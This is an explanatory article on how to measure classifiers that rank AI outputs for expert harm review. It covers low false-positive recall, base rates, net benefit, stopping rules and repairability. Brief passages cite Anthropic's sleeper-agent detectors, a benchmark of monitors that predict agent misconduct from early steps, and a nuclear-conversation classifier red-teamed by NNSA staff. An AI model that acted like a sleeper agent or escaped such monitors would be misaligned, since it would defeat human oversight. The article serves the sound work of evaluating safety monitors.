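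A simpler choice is to report recall at one or more low false-positive rates. Researchers who study privacy attacks on training data do this because an attack that exposes a few people with near certainty is serious even if it performs poorly on average. They report recall at false-positive rates as low as 0.001%, which would mean one false alarm in the example pool.

A classifier with a high AUROC can still have low recall when few false positives are allowed. In 2024, Anthropic published classifiers for detecting sleeper agents, which are language models trained to behave well until a trigger sets off harmful behaviour. The classifiers' AUROCs were between about 97% and 99%. For the headline result, recall was 0.968 at a false-positive rate of 0.05 and 0.895 at 0.01, but it fell to 0.256 at 0.001, which means the detector missed about three quarters of the positive cases.

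In the example pool, the same rates would produce about 100 false alarms with 26 harmful outputs found, 1,000 with 89 found, and 5,000 with 97 found. A budget of 500 reviews falls between the first two cases, so the experts would find between 26 and 89 harmful outputs, and the published figures don't narrow that range. Recall at a false-positive rate of 0.4% or 0.5% would have been far more useful to this team.

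When the number of reviews is fixed, precision at k (the hit rate among the top k outputs) is a more direct measure. Like lift, it doesn't depend on how the outputs are ordered within the top k or below it.

### Logarithmic scales and average precision

Some metrics reward early finds without requiring a cut-off or a value of α. One is pROC, the area under the ROC curve when the false-positive axis is logarithmic, so that the range from 0.01% to 0.1% is as wide as the range from 10% to 100%. It equals the average of −log₁₀(false-positive rate) over the harmful outputs. In the example, pROC is 1.95 for A and 1.91 for B, compared with 0.43 for a random ranking. The logarithmic scale removes most of AUROC's bias towards the bottom of the list, but the two classifiers still score almost the same even though one finds twice as much harm within the budget.

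The score also needs a correction when a harmful output ranks above every harmless one, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. Zhao and colleagues propose a similar score that avoids this problem, the sum of the logarithms of the active compounds' ranks. Its distribution under random ranking is known exactly, so an evaluator can test a classifier against chance without simulation. With ten active compounds among 1,000, a ranking beats chance at the 5% level if the sum of natural logarithms is below 53.4, equivalent to a geometric mean rank below about 208. They found this measure more powerful than BEDROC and slightly better than pROC at telling two rankings apart.

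Average precision is the mean of the precision values at the position of each harmful output, and is closely related to the area under the precision-recall curve. A scores about 0.08 and B about 0.04, while a random ranking scores about 0.001, the prevalence. Average precision is a much better guide to the example than AUROC, and the drug-repurposing review cites evidence by Saito and Rehmsmeier that precision-recall plots are more informative when one class is rare.

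But average precision has a built-in weighting, which may not match the review budget. A single harmful output at position 1 adds 0.01 to the score, as much as eight of the 60 that A spreads over its first 500 positions. A team that reviews all 500 would find only one harmful output in the first case and eight in the second. The score also changes with prevalence, so values from pools with different shares of harmful outputs are not comparable.

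The drug-repurposing review favours another measure, normalized discounted cumulative gain, from search-engine evaluation. An item at position i counts for (2^rel − 1) / log₂(i + 1), where rel is its relevance, and dividing the total by that of an ideal ranking gives a score between 0 and 1. Graded relevance would let a triage team count a severe harm for more than a mild one. However, the logarithmic discount grows very slowly with position. In a pool of 100,000, a harmful output in last place still counts for more than half as much as an equally severe one at position 500, so the measure needs a cut-off at the review budget.

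| Measure | Classifier A | Classifier B | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.5 |
| Partial AUROC, up to 0.5% | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.0025 |
| Partial AUROC, up to 10% | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.05 |
| Recall at a false-positive rate of 0.1% | 14% | 6% | 0.1% |
| Recall at a false-positive rate of 1% | 61% | 38% | 1% |
| Recall at a false-positive rate of 5% | 70% | 95% | 5% |
| pROC | 1.95 | 1.91 | 0.43 |
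| Average precision | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.001 |
| Precision at 500 | 12% | 6% | 0.1% |

### Measures that use the scores themselves

The measures so far use only the order of the outputs. Empereur-mot and colleagues consider this a limitation, because a ranking doesn't show whether the top compounds scored far above the rest or only slightly above them. Their predictiveness curve uses logistic regression to convert each score into a probability of activity, and plots those probabilities from the lowest score to the highest. The curve for a useless method is flat at the prevalence, the overall share of compounds that are active, while the curve for a good method rises steeply at the end. The partial total gain summarizes how far the curve departs from the prevalence in the top part of the list.

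The two approaches can rank the same programs in opposite orders. On one protein, the retinoic X receptor, the program ICM had an enrichment of 24.1 in the top 2% and Surflex-dock had 16.8. But ICM's partial total gain was 0.026, compared with 0.308 for Surflex-dock. Empereur-mot and colleagues conclude that ICM ranked the active compounds well but that its score differences were a poor indicator of activity, so a score threshold taken from this test would not be reliable for selecting new compounds.

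The higher enrichment is the better guide for a triage team that always reads the top 500 outputs. The partial total gain matters when an operator fixes the threshold in advance.

### The hit enrichment curve

Ash and Hughes-Oliver recommend the hit enrichment curve, which plots recall against the fraction tested. Users decide what counts as early by reading the curve at the fractions they care about, and no hidden weighting affects the result. In the example, A's curve is higher at first, but B's crosses it at about 2,950 reviews, where each classifier has found about 65 harmful outputs. A is therefore the better choice for smaller budgets and B for larger ones, which no single score would show.

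When harm is as rare as in the example, the curve looks almost identical to the ROC curve, because nearly every output reviewed is harmless and the two horizontal axes differ by at most 0.1 percentage points. Unlike the ROC curve, it shows the experts' workload directly on the horizontal axis, but that axis needs a logarithmic scale. The first 500 outputs would occupy only half a millimetre of an ordinary plot ten centimetres wide, but they take up more than half the width of a logarithmic axis that runs from one output to 100,000.

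The left end of the curve is also based on the fewest cases. *TopU-LBVS* (Zhou, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a drug-screening benchmark covering 93 proteins, uses enrichment in the top 1% as its main measure and the area under the precision-recall curve as a secondary one, with AUROC and BEDROC in an appendix. For the part of the benchmark with little data, it uses enrichment in the top 10% instead, because values for the top 1% and 5% were unstable in the smallest test sets. Under the split the paper describes, a library of 400 compounds leaves about 80 for testing, and 1% of that is less than one compound. A triage test of that size would have the same problem, which confidence bands around the curve make visible.

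## How does the rarity of harmful outputs change the numbers?

A random sample of deployment traffic contains very few harmful outputs, so evaluators usually build test sets with a much larger share of them, often half. The hit rate on such a set does not apply to deployment, but an evaluator can calculate the deployment hit rate from the classifier's recall, its false-positive rate and the prevalence of harmful outputs in deployment.

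### From recall to hit rate

Let π be the prevalence, R the recall and F the false-positive rate. Harmful outputs above the threshold make up a share πR of the pool, and harmless ones a share (1 − π)F. The hit rate, or precision, is the harmful part of the total:

hit rate = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F).

Bayes' rule turns the probability that the classifier flags a harmful output into the probability that a flagged output is harmful. For classifier A at 500 reviews, it gives 0.0006 / (0.0006 + 0.0044) = 12%, which matches the 60 harmful outputs found in 500 reviews.

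The rule is simpler in terms of odds. The odds that a flagged output is harmful equal the odds in the whole pool multiplied by R / F, which chemists call ROC enrichment.

Here are the results for an invented classifier with a recall of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.01, in pools of 100,000 outputs:

| Prevalence | Harmful outputs flagged | Harmless outputs flagged | Hit rate | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
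| 50% | 45,000 | 500 | 98.9% | 2.0 |
| 10% | 9,000 | 900 | 90.9% | 9.1 |
| 1% | 900 | 990 | 47.6% | 47.6 |
| 0.1% | 90 | 999 | 8.3% | 82.6 |
| 0.01% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% | 89.2 |

The hit rate falls because false alarms level off at about 1,000 while the number of harmful outputs keeps falling. Lift rises because it equals recall divided by the flag rate. Recall stays at 90%, but the flag rate drops from 45.5% to 1.01% as harmful outputs become rarer. The flag rate cannot drop below the false-positive rate of 1%, so lift approaches R / F = 90. In the half-harmful pool, lift stays below 2 because it cannot exceed 1 / prevalence.

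An evaluator should report both the hit rate and the lift because either can mislead on its own. Even with a lift of 89, experts would read 112 outputs for every harmful one they found if the prevalence were 0.01%. A hit rate of 8.3% could come from this classifier in a pool where harm is rare, or from random selection in a pool where 8.3% of outputs are harmful.

The table assumes a fixed threshold. If the review budget is fixed instead, lift equals recall divided by the review fraction and barely depends on prevalence. If only 10 of the 100,000 outputs were harmful and A still placed 60% of them in the top 500, its lift would remain 120, but its hit rate would fall from 12% to 1.2%.

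### The base-rate argument

People often overlook prevalence when they interpret a test result, an error known as the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies this idea to software that monitors computer systems for break-ins. Its first example is a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

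His main example is a small computer installation that produces a million log records a day. He assumes two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, so the prevalence is 2 in 100,000. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. If it caught only 70% of intrusions, that share would fall only to 58%. But at a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms would be real, even if the detector caught every intrusion.

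Axelsson concluded that false alarms, rather than missed intrusions, limit what intrusion detectors can do. He recommended comparing the number of false alarms with the number of intrusions expected, because almost any number looks small beside a million harmless records. He found that several detectors in published tests had false-positive rates 10 to 1,000 times higher than his requirement allowed, although the best came close to meeting it.

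The right requirement depends on how people react to false alarms. Axelsson assumed that a single security officer, probably with other duties, would soon ignore a system if half of its alarms were false. He had no experiments on intrusion detection to support this and relied on research about operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants. Triage can work with far more false alarms, so a hit rate of 12% may be good enough.

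Rarity also makes the outputs that nobody reviews look safe. With A, 99.96% of the outputs below the cut-off are harmless, and with B, 99.93%. If 500 outputs were instead chosen for review at random, 99.90% of the rest would be harmless. Reporting that more than 99.9% of unflagged outputs are harmless is therefore almost no evidence that the classifier works.

### Which measures change with prevalence

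The mix of harmful and harmless outputs does not affect recall, the false-positive rate or any measure built from these two rates alone, such as ROC enrichment. For the invented classifier, the measures divide as follows:

| Measure | 50% harmful | 1% harmful | 0.1% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| False-positive rate | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| ROC enrichment | 90 | 90 | 90 |
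| Youden's index | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.945 | 0.945 | 0.945 |
| Hit rate | 98.9% | 47.6% | 8.3% |
| Lift | 2.0 | 47.6 | 82.6 |
| F1 | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| Accuracy | 94.5% | 98.9% | 99.0% |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and accuracy is the share of all outputs that the classifier labels correctly. Accuracy is particularly unhelpful when harm is rare. In the running example, a classifier that flagged nothing would be 99.9% accurate, compared with 99.5% for A.

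Among the measures of a whole ranking, AUROC, partial AUROC and pROC do not depend on the prevalence of harmful outputs. Average precision does, and so does BEDROC unless α times the prevalence is small.

### Balanced accuracy and Youden's index

Independence from prevalence is attractive, and Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue for choosing classifiers by a measure that has it. They study judges, meaning language models or people who label the responses of other models, and the aim is to learn which model breaks a rule more often. If a share x of a model's responses break the rule, the judge will flag a share

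y = Rx + F(1 − x).

A true difference of Δx between two models therefore appears as a difference of (R − F)Δx. The factor R − F is Youden's index, J. A judge with a J of 0.5 halves every difference, which makes the better model harder to identify. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of harmless outputs that the judge does not flag. It equals (J + 1) / 2, so it ranks judges in the same order as J.

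Collot and colleagues simulated 100,000 choices among three judges. In 75% of them, selecting by balanced accuracy identified the judge that ranked five models most accurately, compared with 68% when selecting by accuracy and 62% by F1.

This is good evidence for using J to compare models, but a review list has a different purpose. In one of the paper's examples, 83 of 1,000 responses break the rule. A lenient judge finds 63 of them with 133 false alarms, and a stricter judge finds 47 with 69 false alarms. J is higher for the lenient judge (0.61 versus 0.49), although its precision is 32% and the stricter judge's is 41%. With the same error rates in the running example's pool, the lenient judge would flag about 14,600 outputs and the stricter one about 7,600, but the experts only have time to review 500.

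J gives one percentage point of recall the same weight as one point of the false-positive rate, although the latter covers 999 times as many outputs in that pool. Collot and colleagues recommend setting the threshold where J is highest. For both classifiers, that is at position 5,000, which is ten times the review budget. J there is 0.65 for A and 0.90 for B, so an evaluator who followed this advice would choose B, which is the wrong classifier for 500 reviews.

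Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, objects that maximizing J implies a judgment about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, and that this ratio changes with prevalence. Maximizing J weights the two errors equally at a prevalence of 50%, but at 0.1% it weights a miss 999 times as heavily as a false alarm. Smits doubts that such a ratio reflects what decision makers want. *From blue November to broader diagnosis* (2025) recommends the index for medical tests, but also holds that which error matters more is a clinical question, not a statistical one. Collot and colleagues acknowledge that a judge with higher balanced accuracy may have lower precision, and they advise checking the underlying error counts.

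### Recalculating precision for deployment

Two evaluations from 2026 use their measured error rates to recalculate precision at a lower prevalence. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether a monitor can predict an agent's misconduct from its early steps. It contains 1,000 synthetic action sequences in five domains, including academia, cybersecurity and politics. Each task has an ethical and an unethical version, and the monitor is given only the steps before the first openly unethical one.

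The researchers recalculated precision at a prevalence of 8%, roughly the share of malicious queries in real user traffic. They acknowledge that this share is only a proxy for how often models produce harmful outputs.

| Monitor | F1 on the balanced test | Share of unethical cases missed | Precision at 8% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 0.839 | 13.9% | 34.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.815 | 30.8% | 100% |
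| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 0.796 | 26.8% | 89.2% |
| Qwen3-8B-Instruct | 0.727 | 31.8% | 44.5% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.455 | 62.1% | 89.6% |

On the balanced test, Gemma3-27B had the highest F1 of these five, but at 8% prevalence about two thirds of its flags would be wrong. None of the five met the researchers' standard of missing at most 25% of unethical cases with a precision of at least 70%. A prevalence of 8% is high for agent monitoring. Gemma3-27B's results imply a false-positive rate of about 14%, and at the running example's prevalence of 0.1% its hit rate would be about 0.6%.

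GPT-5.4's precision of 100% means that it raised no false alarms in the test, but its true false-positive rate could still be above zero. If that rate is p, the probability of seeing no false positives in n independent harmless cases is (1 − p)^n. This probability is 5% when p is about 3 / n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. A test with no false positives in n harmless cases is therefore compatible, at the 95% level, with a rate as high as about 3 / n, a result known as the rule of three.

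If 500 of the benchmark's 1,000 sequences are ethical, GPT-5.4's false-positive rate could be as high as 0.6%. Its precision could then be as low as 91% at a prevalence of 8%, and 10% at a prevalence of 0.1%.

Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, builds this kind of uncertainty into the results. The study tested Tuteliq Detect, a commercial service that screens messages for fraud and abuse, on 1,179 harmful and 1,153 harmless synthetic cases in English, Ukrainian and mixtures of Ukrainian with other languages. A company engaged by the vendor commissioned the study, but according to Tuzhykov the vendor had no editorial control.

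For the English cases, the study calculated precision at prevalences of 1%, 5% and 10%. It used the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for recall and the upper end for the false-positive rate, which gives a cautious estimate:

| Category | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision on the balanced test | Cautious precision at 1% / 5% / 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment fraud | 84.9% | 0% | 100% | 19.5% / 55.7% / 72.7% |
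| Money-mule recruitment | 94.1% | 1.7% | 98.2% | 12.8% / 43.4% / 61.8% |
| Social engineering | 92.5% | 4.3% | 95.7% | 8.3% / 32.1% / 49.9% |
| Romance scams | 85.5% | 0% | 100% | 20.0% / 56.5% / 73.3% |
| Gambling harm | 85.6% | 0% | 100% | 20.0% / 56.6% / 73.4% |
| Bullying | 89.1% | 1.7% | 98.1% | 11.9% / 41.4% / 59.9% |

Three categories had no false positives, but each had only 115 to 118 harmless cases, so the data are still consistent with a false positive rate as high as 3.2%. The rule of three would give an upper limit of only about 2.6%, because it leaves 5% of the probability above the limit, while Tuzhykov's two-sided intervals leave 2.5%.

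Calculating precision at several prevalences is sensible when an operator does not know the true prevalence. But even 1% may be higher than the true figure on some platforms. At 0.1%, the same cautious limits would give a precision of about 2.4% for payment fraud.

### When recall and the false-positive rate change too

These calculations assume that recall and the false-positive rate stay the same in deployment. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* treats both rates as stable for practical purposes but notes that the study population can affect them. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (2016) describes a review of 23 meta-analyses, about a third of which showed a significant association between prevalence and one of these rates. It also cites an exercise test for heart disease whose likelihood ratio (recall divided by the false-positive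 rate) was 17.0 in patients with lower blood pressure and 3.8 in those with higher blood pressure.

The rates shift when the mix of cases changes, because each rate is an average over different kinds of case. Tuzhykov's service caught 95.1% of messages written by perpetrators and 89.9% of those from victims describing ongoing harm, but only 63.6% of reports from third parties. If half of a platform's harmful messages came from perpetrators and half from third parties, the same classifier's recall would be about 79%.

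The service's false positive rate also varied with the type of harmless message. It flagged 5.8% of those made by removing the harmful element from a harmful message, 1.3% of legitimate messages on the same topics and none of the 99 unrelated everyday messages. Most of the harmless messages were designed to resemble harmful ones, so the precision figures are probably too low for ordinary traffic, though they may be too high for a platform where most messages concern money, dating or games.

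Recall may also depend on which model wrote the text. It was 93.6% on cases written by Claude, but 67.9% on a small control set written by a Qwen model. The control set had only 28 harmful cases, too few for a precise estimate, but the gap suggests that recall measured on text from one or two models may not hold for other text.

When harm is rare, a change in the harmless outputs usually lowers the hit rate more than a change in the harmful ones. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the invented classifier has a hit rate of 8.3%. That would drop to 5.7% if recall fell by a third, from 0.90 to 0.60, and to 4.3% if the false-positive rate doubled from 1% to 2%.

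Tests often vary the harmful cases more carefully than the harmless ones. Axelsson criticised a large evaluation of intrusion detectors for this. The evaluation was done for DARPA, the US defence department's research agency. Detection rates fell sharply on attacks that were new to the detectors, but false alarms did not increase. He suspected this was because the test used new attacks with the same kind of background traffic, but he could not check because US export rules prevented him from getting the data.

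### A classifier for nuclear weapons conversations

In August 2025, Anthropic announced a classifier that separates worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic developed it with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency responsible for the nuclear stockpile. According to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025), the NNSA drew up the classifier's list of warning signs during a year of tests in which staff tried to get dangerous information out of Claude.

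The classifier labeled 96.2% of synthetic prompts correctly. It detected 94.8% of the harmful ones and produced no false positives. Anthropic concluded that the classifier was unlikely to flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions.

Anthropic said only that the test used "hundreds" of prompts, but FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports more than 300. We can estimate how many were harmless from the published percentages. If every error was a missed harmful prompt, the overall error rate of 3.8% equals the miss rate of 5.2% multiplied by the harmful share of the prompts. That share is then about 73%, so about 27% of the prompts were harmless, or roughly 80 of 300.

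By the rule of three, no false positives in about 80 harmless prompts is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to about 3.7%. At that rate, precision would be:

| Prevalence | Lowest precision compatible with the test |
|---|---|
| 50% | 96% |
| 1% | 21% |
| 0.1% | 2.5% |
| 0.01% | 0.3% |

In a pool like the running example's, the classifier would find about 95 of the 100 harmful outputs, but it might also flag as many as 3,700 harmless ones. The true number of false positives could be far lower, but the test was too small to tell. For at least half of the flags to be correct at a prevalence of 0.1%, the false-positive rate would have to be below about 0.095%. Showing this would take around 3,200 harmless prompts with no false positives, about 40 times as many harmless prompts as the test appears to have contained.

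Even the 3.7% limit holds only if the harmless prompts were a fair sample of deployment traffic and the test was independent of the classifier's development. Anthropic had refined the classifier over repeated rounds of testing and feedback from the NNSA. If the final figures include prompts from earlier rounds, the true rate could be above 3.7%.

Anthropic then ran the classifier on a percentage of Claude's traffic, where it did produce false positives. When events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, it flagged some conversations that were only about those events. Anthropic identified them as harmless with hierarchical summarization, which combines several flagged conversations for more context. The classifier also caught deliberately harmful prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running.

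Anthropic judged that the classifier worked well on real conversations, but did not publish how many conversations the classifier flagged or how many of those proved harmful. Those two counts would have given the hit rate in deployment directly.

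## How do review costs decide which classifier is better and where reviewing should stop?

So far, the running example has used a fixed budget of 500 reviews. An operator can often pay for more or fewer, and whether another review is worth paying for depends on its cost and on the value of finding a harmful output.

### The stopping rule

Suppose a review costs c and each harmful output an expert finds is worth V to the operator. If the next output on the list has a probability p of being harmful, reviewing it gains p × V on average and costs c. The review is worthwhile as long as pV exceeds c, which means

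p > c / V.

If harmful outputs become rarer further down the list, experts should keep reviewing until the chance that the next output is harmful (p) falls to the cost of a review divided by the value of finding a harmful output (c / V), or until the budget runs out. At $50 a review, this threshold is 2.5% if finding a harmful output is worth $2,000, and 0.5% if it is worth $10,000.

V is the harm that the review averts, which in triage may be much less than the harm the output does.

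The p in the rule is the hit rate of the next output, not the average hit rate so far. Early hits keep the average high long after further reviews have started to cost more than they return. The table shows the two classifiers band by band. Reviews per hit is 1 divided by the hit rate, and multiplying it by $50 gives the cost per hit.

| Classifier and positions | Harmful outputs | Hit rate in the band | Reviews per hit | Cost per hit |
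|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 1 to 500 | 60 | 12% | 8.3 | $417 |
| A, 501 to 5,000 | 10 | 0.22% | 450 | $22,500 |
| A, 5,001 to 100,000 | 30 | 0.03% | 3,167 | $158,333 |
| B, 1 to 500 | 30 | 6% | 16.7 | $833 |
| B, 501 to 5,000 | 65 | 1.44% | 69 | $3,462 |
| B, 5,001 to 100,000 | 5 | 0.005% | 19,000 | $950,000 |

A band is worth reading if its cost per hit is below V. Suppose a catch is worth $10,000 and the operator considers extending A's list to 5,000. The extra 4,500 reviews would cost $225,000 and find ten harmful outputs, worth $100,000 in total, even though the average hit rate over all 5,000 outputs is 1.4%, well above the threshold of 0.5%.

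Here is the net value of each list after paying for the reviews:

| Value of a catch | A, 500 reviews | A, 5,000 reviews | B, 500 reviews | B, 5,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $95,000 | −$110,000 | $35,000 | −$60,000 |
| $10,000 | $575,000 | $450,000 | $275,000 | $700,000 |

If a catch is worth $2,000, A is the better classifier and neither list is worth extending. At $10,000, B's 5,000 reviews net $125,000 more than A's best list. B overtakes A when the value of a catch, V, passes about $6,430, where 60V − 25,000 equals 95V − 250,000. But if the team can't do more than 500 reviews, A is still better at $10,000, by $300,000. The better classifier therefore depends on the review budget, and the value of a catch determines how large a budget is worthwhile.

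A team that can't estimate V can work backwards from its budget. If it uses B and chooses to stop at 500 reviews, it is acting as if a catch were worth less than about $3,460. If the team thinks a catch is worth more than that, it should review more outputs.

### Net benefit

Medical researchers use the same reasoning to evaluate models that predict disease. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, introduced a method that compares models by the consequences of acting on them. Its central measure is net benefit, which *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* defines in terms equivalent to

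net benefit = recall × prevalence − false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence) × pₜ / (1 − pₜ).

Here pₜ is the threshold probability, the lowest risk at which a doctor would intervene. In an example from *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models*, missing a cancer is four times as harmful as an unnecessary procedure, so the patient should have the procedure when the risk exceeds 1 / (4 + 1), or 20%.

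In triage, a false alarm loses c and a hit gains V − c once the operator has paid for the review. The odds at the threshold are therefore c / (V − c), which makes pₜ equal to c / V, as in the stopping rule. At $2,000 a catch the odds are 50 / 1,950, so 39 wasted reviews cancel out one hit. Per 100,000 outputs, the net benefit is

60 − 440 / 39 ≈ 48.7 for A, and 30 − 470 / 39 ≈ 17.9 for B.

Multiplying by $1,950 gives the $95,000 and $35,000 in the table. Net benefit requires only the ratio of the two costs, so an operator who believes that a catch justifies 40 reviews can compare classifiers without putting a dollar value on a catch or a review.

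A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of thresholds and compares it with the default policies of treating everyone (here, reading the whole pool) and treating no one. In the example, A has the higher net benefit at thresholds between 0.78% and 12%, and B has the higher net benefit at almost all lower ones. Reading the whole pool has a positive net benefit only when the threshold is below the prevalence of 0.1%, that is, when a catch is worth more than $50,000.

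The usual calculation assumes enough capacity to act on every case above the threshold. *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, by Singh, Shah and Vickers, provides a version for limited resources, called realized net benefit. For example, an intensive care unit with three free beds can't admit a fourth patient, however high the predicted risk. At $10,000 a catch, B could yield $700,000 if the triage team had enough capacity, but a team limited to 500 reviews would realize only $275,000.

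### Estimating the hit rate of the next output

A classifier's scores may rank outputs well but be poor estimates of probability. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of prediction models in heart surgery, notes that such miscalibration lowers net benefit because people act at the wrong threshold.

*Teaching a small classifier to spend expensive attention wisely* (Andrews, 2026) describes a classifier that searches about 2.8 million pages of Californian police records for notices telling officers they are under investigation. Training gave extra weight to the rare notices, which inflated the middle scores. Only about one in five pages with a score of 0.44 was a notice. If a page is worth reading only when it has at least a 40% chance of being a notice, an operator who treated the scores as probabilities would read these pages at a loss.

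Andrews chose a different cut-off for each use of the classifier, according to what was scarce:

| Use | Scarce resource | Cut-off | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction by a language model | Cost of each call | 0.63 | 80.7% | 88.0% |
| Human review queue | Reviewers' time | 0.52 | 91.7% | 75.2% |
| Complete dataset | Completeness | 0.42 | 95.4% | 68.9% |

She thinks it makes sense to lower the cut-off for human reviewers because a person can dismiss a wrong page in a second, while a missed notice is lost from the record. This means c is small compared with V.

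We can also use her figures to calculate the hit rate among the pages that each lower cut-off adds. It is about 36% for pages scoring between 0.63 and 0.52, and about 22% for those between 0.52 and 0.42, although precision for the whole list is still 69% at the lowest cut-off. These estimates come from only 462 test pages, and precision would be lower in the full collection, where notices are rarer.

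When scores aren't probabilities, a team can estimate p from the latest verdicts, for example as the hit rate over the last few hundred reviews. This estimate is rough when the threshold is low. If the threshold and the true hit rate are both 0.5%, 200 reviews in a row will produce no hits 37% of the time, so one such run isn't enough reason to stop.

### Severity, repairability and reading time

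Not all catches are worth the same, and not all reviews take the same time. The natural extension is to rank outputs by expected benefit per unit of cost:

priority = probability of harm × severity × chance that review can repair or contain the harm / cost of the review.

Suppose an agent transcript has a 30% chance of being harmful and takes an hour to read, while each chat answer has a 5% chance and takes five minutes. An expert with one hour would find 0.3 harmful outputs on average by reading the transcript and 0.6 by reading 12 answers, so the answers should come first even though each is much less likely to be harmful. If harm by the agent were five times as severe, the transcript would come first.

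Ranking by this ratio does not always produce the best selection. Suppose an expert has 60 minutes and three outputs to choose from:

| Output | Reading time | Expected benefit | Benefit per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 20 minutes | $300 | $15 |
| Y | 30 minutes | $390 | $13 |
| Z | 30 minutes | $390 | $13 |

Ranking by the ratio selects X, then Y, and leaves ten minutes, too few for Z. The total is $690, but Y and Z together would fill the hour and bring $780. Finding the best set means comparing combinations of outputs, because an expert reads each output in full or not at all. Computer scientists call this the 0-1 knapsack problem, after the task of packing the most valuable items into a bag that can carry a limited weight.

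For most review teams the difference is small. Ranking by ratio and stopping at the first output that doesn't fit loses less than the expected benefit of that output. That loss matters when a team is reviewing three long transcripts, but hardly at all when it is reviewing 500 short answers.

A more serious problem is that the formula adds up benefits as if each catch were independent. If 20 harmful outputs come from one user's campaign, finding one may be enough to stop that user, so finding the other 19 would add little. A team could group related outputs before ranking them.

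### An experiment on repairability

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, tested a priority formula of this kind on 720 answers to questions about financial reports and scientific claims. They made 360 answers wrong on purpose, using five types of error, and matched them with 360 correct answers in a similar style. One ranking used only the estimated risk that an answer was wrong, while the other multiplied that risk by an assumed repair value and impact for each type of error. The main test gave every review the same cost, so it did not account for reading time.

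The repair value was high if the evidence showed what to correct and left only one clear correction. Separate rules determined which errors counted as repaired once a reviewer had seen them. For example, a wrong number counted as repaired if the evidence contained the right one.

With a budget of 20%, or 144 reviews, the two rankings found almost the same number of wrong answers. The risk ranking left 60.5% of the 360 wrong answers unreviewed, and the priority ranking left 60.0%, the lowest possible with that budget. But reviewers using the risk ranking would have repaired about 43 errors, leaving 88.1% uncorrected, while those using the priority ranking would have repaired about 102, leaving 71.6%.

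Here is what the priority ranking selected in one run:

| Type of error | Assumed repair value | Assumed impact | Counted as repairable | Left unreviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed number | 1.00 | 1 | 60 of 60 | 6.7% |
| Reversed direction | 0.81 | 1 | 60 of 60 | 50.0% |
| Unsupported addition | 0.42 | 2 | 32 of 60 | 78.3% |
| Mismatched conclusion | 0.20 | 3 | 0 of 120 | 62.5% |
| Distorted scope | 0.09 | 2 | 0 of 60 | 100% |

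The gain came from reviewing more answers with wrong numbers and none with distorted scope. But the share of wrongness left unreviewed, weighted by assumed impact, rose from 0.549 to 0.668, because many of the severe errors were hard to repair. A safety team might reject that tradeoff, since an expert who can't undo a severe harm may still be able to prevent another.

The advantage after repair held at every budget tested, from 5% to 40%. In a separate comparison, every ranking used the same risk scores from a stronger checking model. Ranking by risk alone left 0.767 uncorrected. Adding the repair value lowered this to 0.600, and adding impact as well raised it to 0.667. The formula therefore improved the result without better detection.

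However, the test strongly favours repairability. Half of the answers were wrong, so nearly all 144 reviews found an error under either ranking (a hit rate of about 99% for risk and 100% for priority), and the rankings could differ only in which errors were reviewed. In the running example, A's hit rate is 12%, so better detection could still improve the list a great deal. When Park and colleagues reduced the share of wrong answers to 5%, the priority ranking still left less uncorrected (0.551 against 0.632 for the risk ranking), but its advantage was about half as large.

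The errors were also synthetic, and no human reviewer repaired them. Both the assumed repair values and the rules for counting repairs depended on the type of error, so a ranking that used those values was likely to do well under those rules. The result was also sensitive to the scores behind the repair values. When they were raised by 0.2, the gain disappeared, and the priority ranking left 0.888 uncorrected, compared with 0.881 for risk alone. When they were changed randomly by up to 0.3, the priority ranking did better 84.3% of the time. The experiment supports including repairability in the ranking, but an operator would need to measure it from past reviews.

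### Comparisons at a fixed budget

Two other papers from 2026 compare ways of choosing which answers to review. Both test a probe, a small classifier trained on a language model's internal activations, against signals from the model's output.

*Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) used calculation questions about company filings. About 30% of the answers by Qwen3-8B, an open model, were wrong. With a budget to review 20% of the answers, the probe caught 45% of the errors. Asking the model whether its own answer was true caught 37%, a trained combination of output signals caught 38%, and random selection caught 20%.

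Wang also reports budgets of 10% and 30%, which makes it possible to estimate how the hit rate falls down the list:

| Part of the ranking | Errors caught, probe | Hit rate, probe | Errors caught, self-assessment | Hit rate, self-assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 27% | 81% | 22% | 66% |
| Next 10% | 18% | 54% | 15% | 45% |
| Next 10% | 13% | 39% | 13% | 39% |

The probe's hit rate averages about 58% over the top 30%, but only 39% over the last third of those reviews. If a review cost half as much as a catch was worth, the team should stop after 20%. The probe also finds errors at a higher rate than the other ranking only in the first 20%, and after that the two rates are the same.

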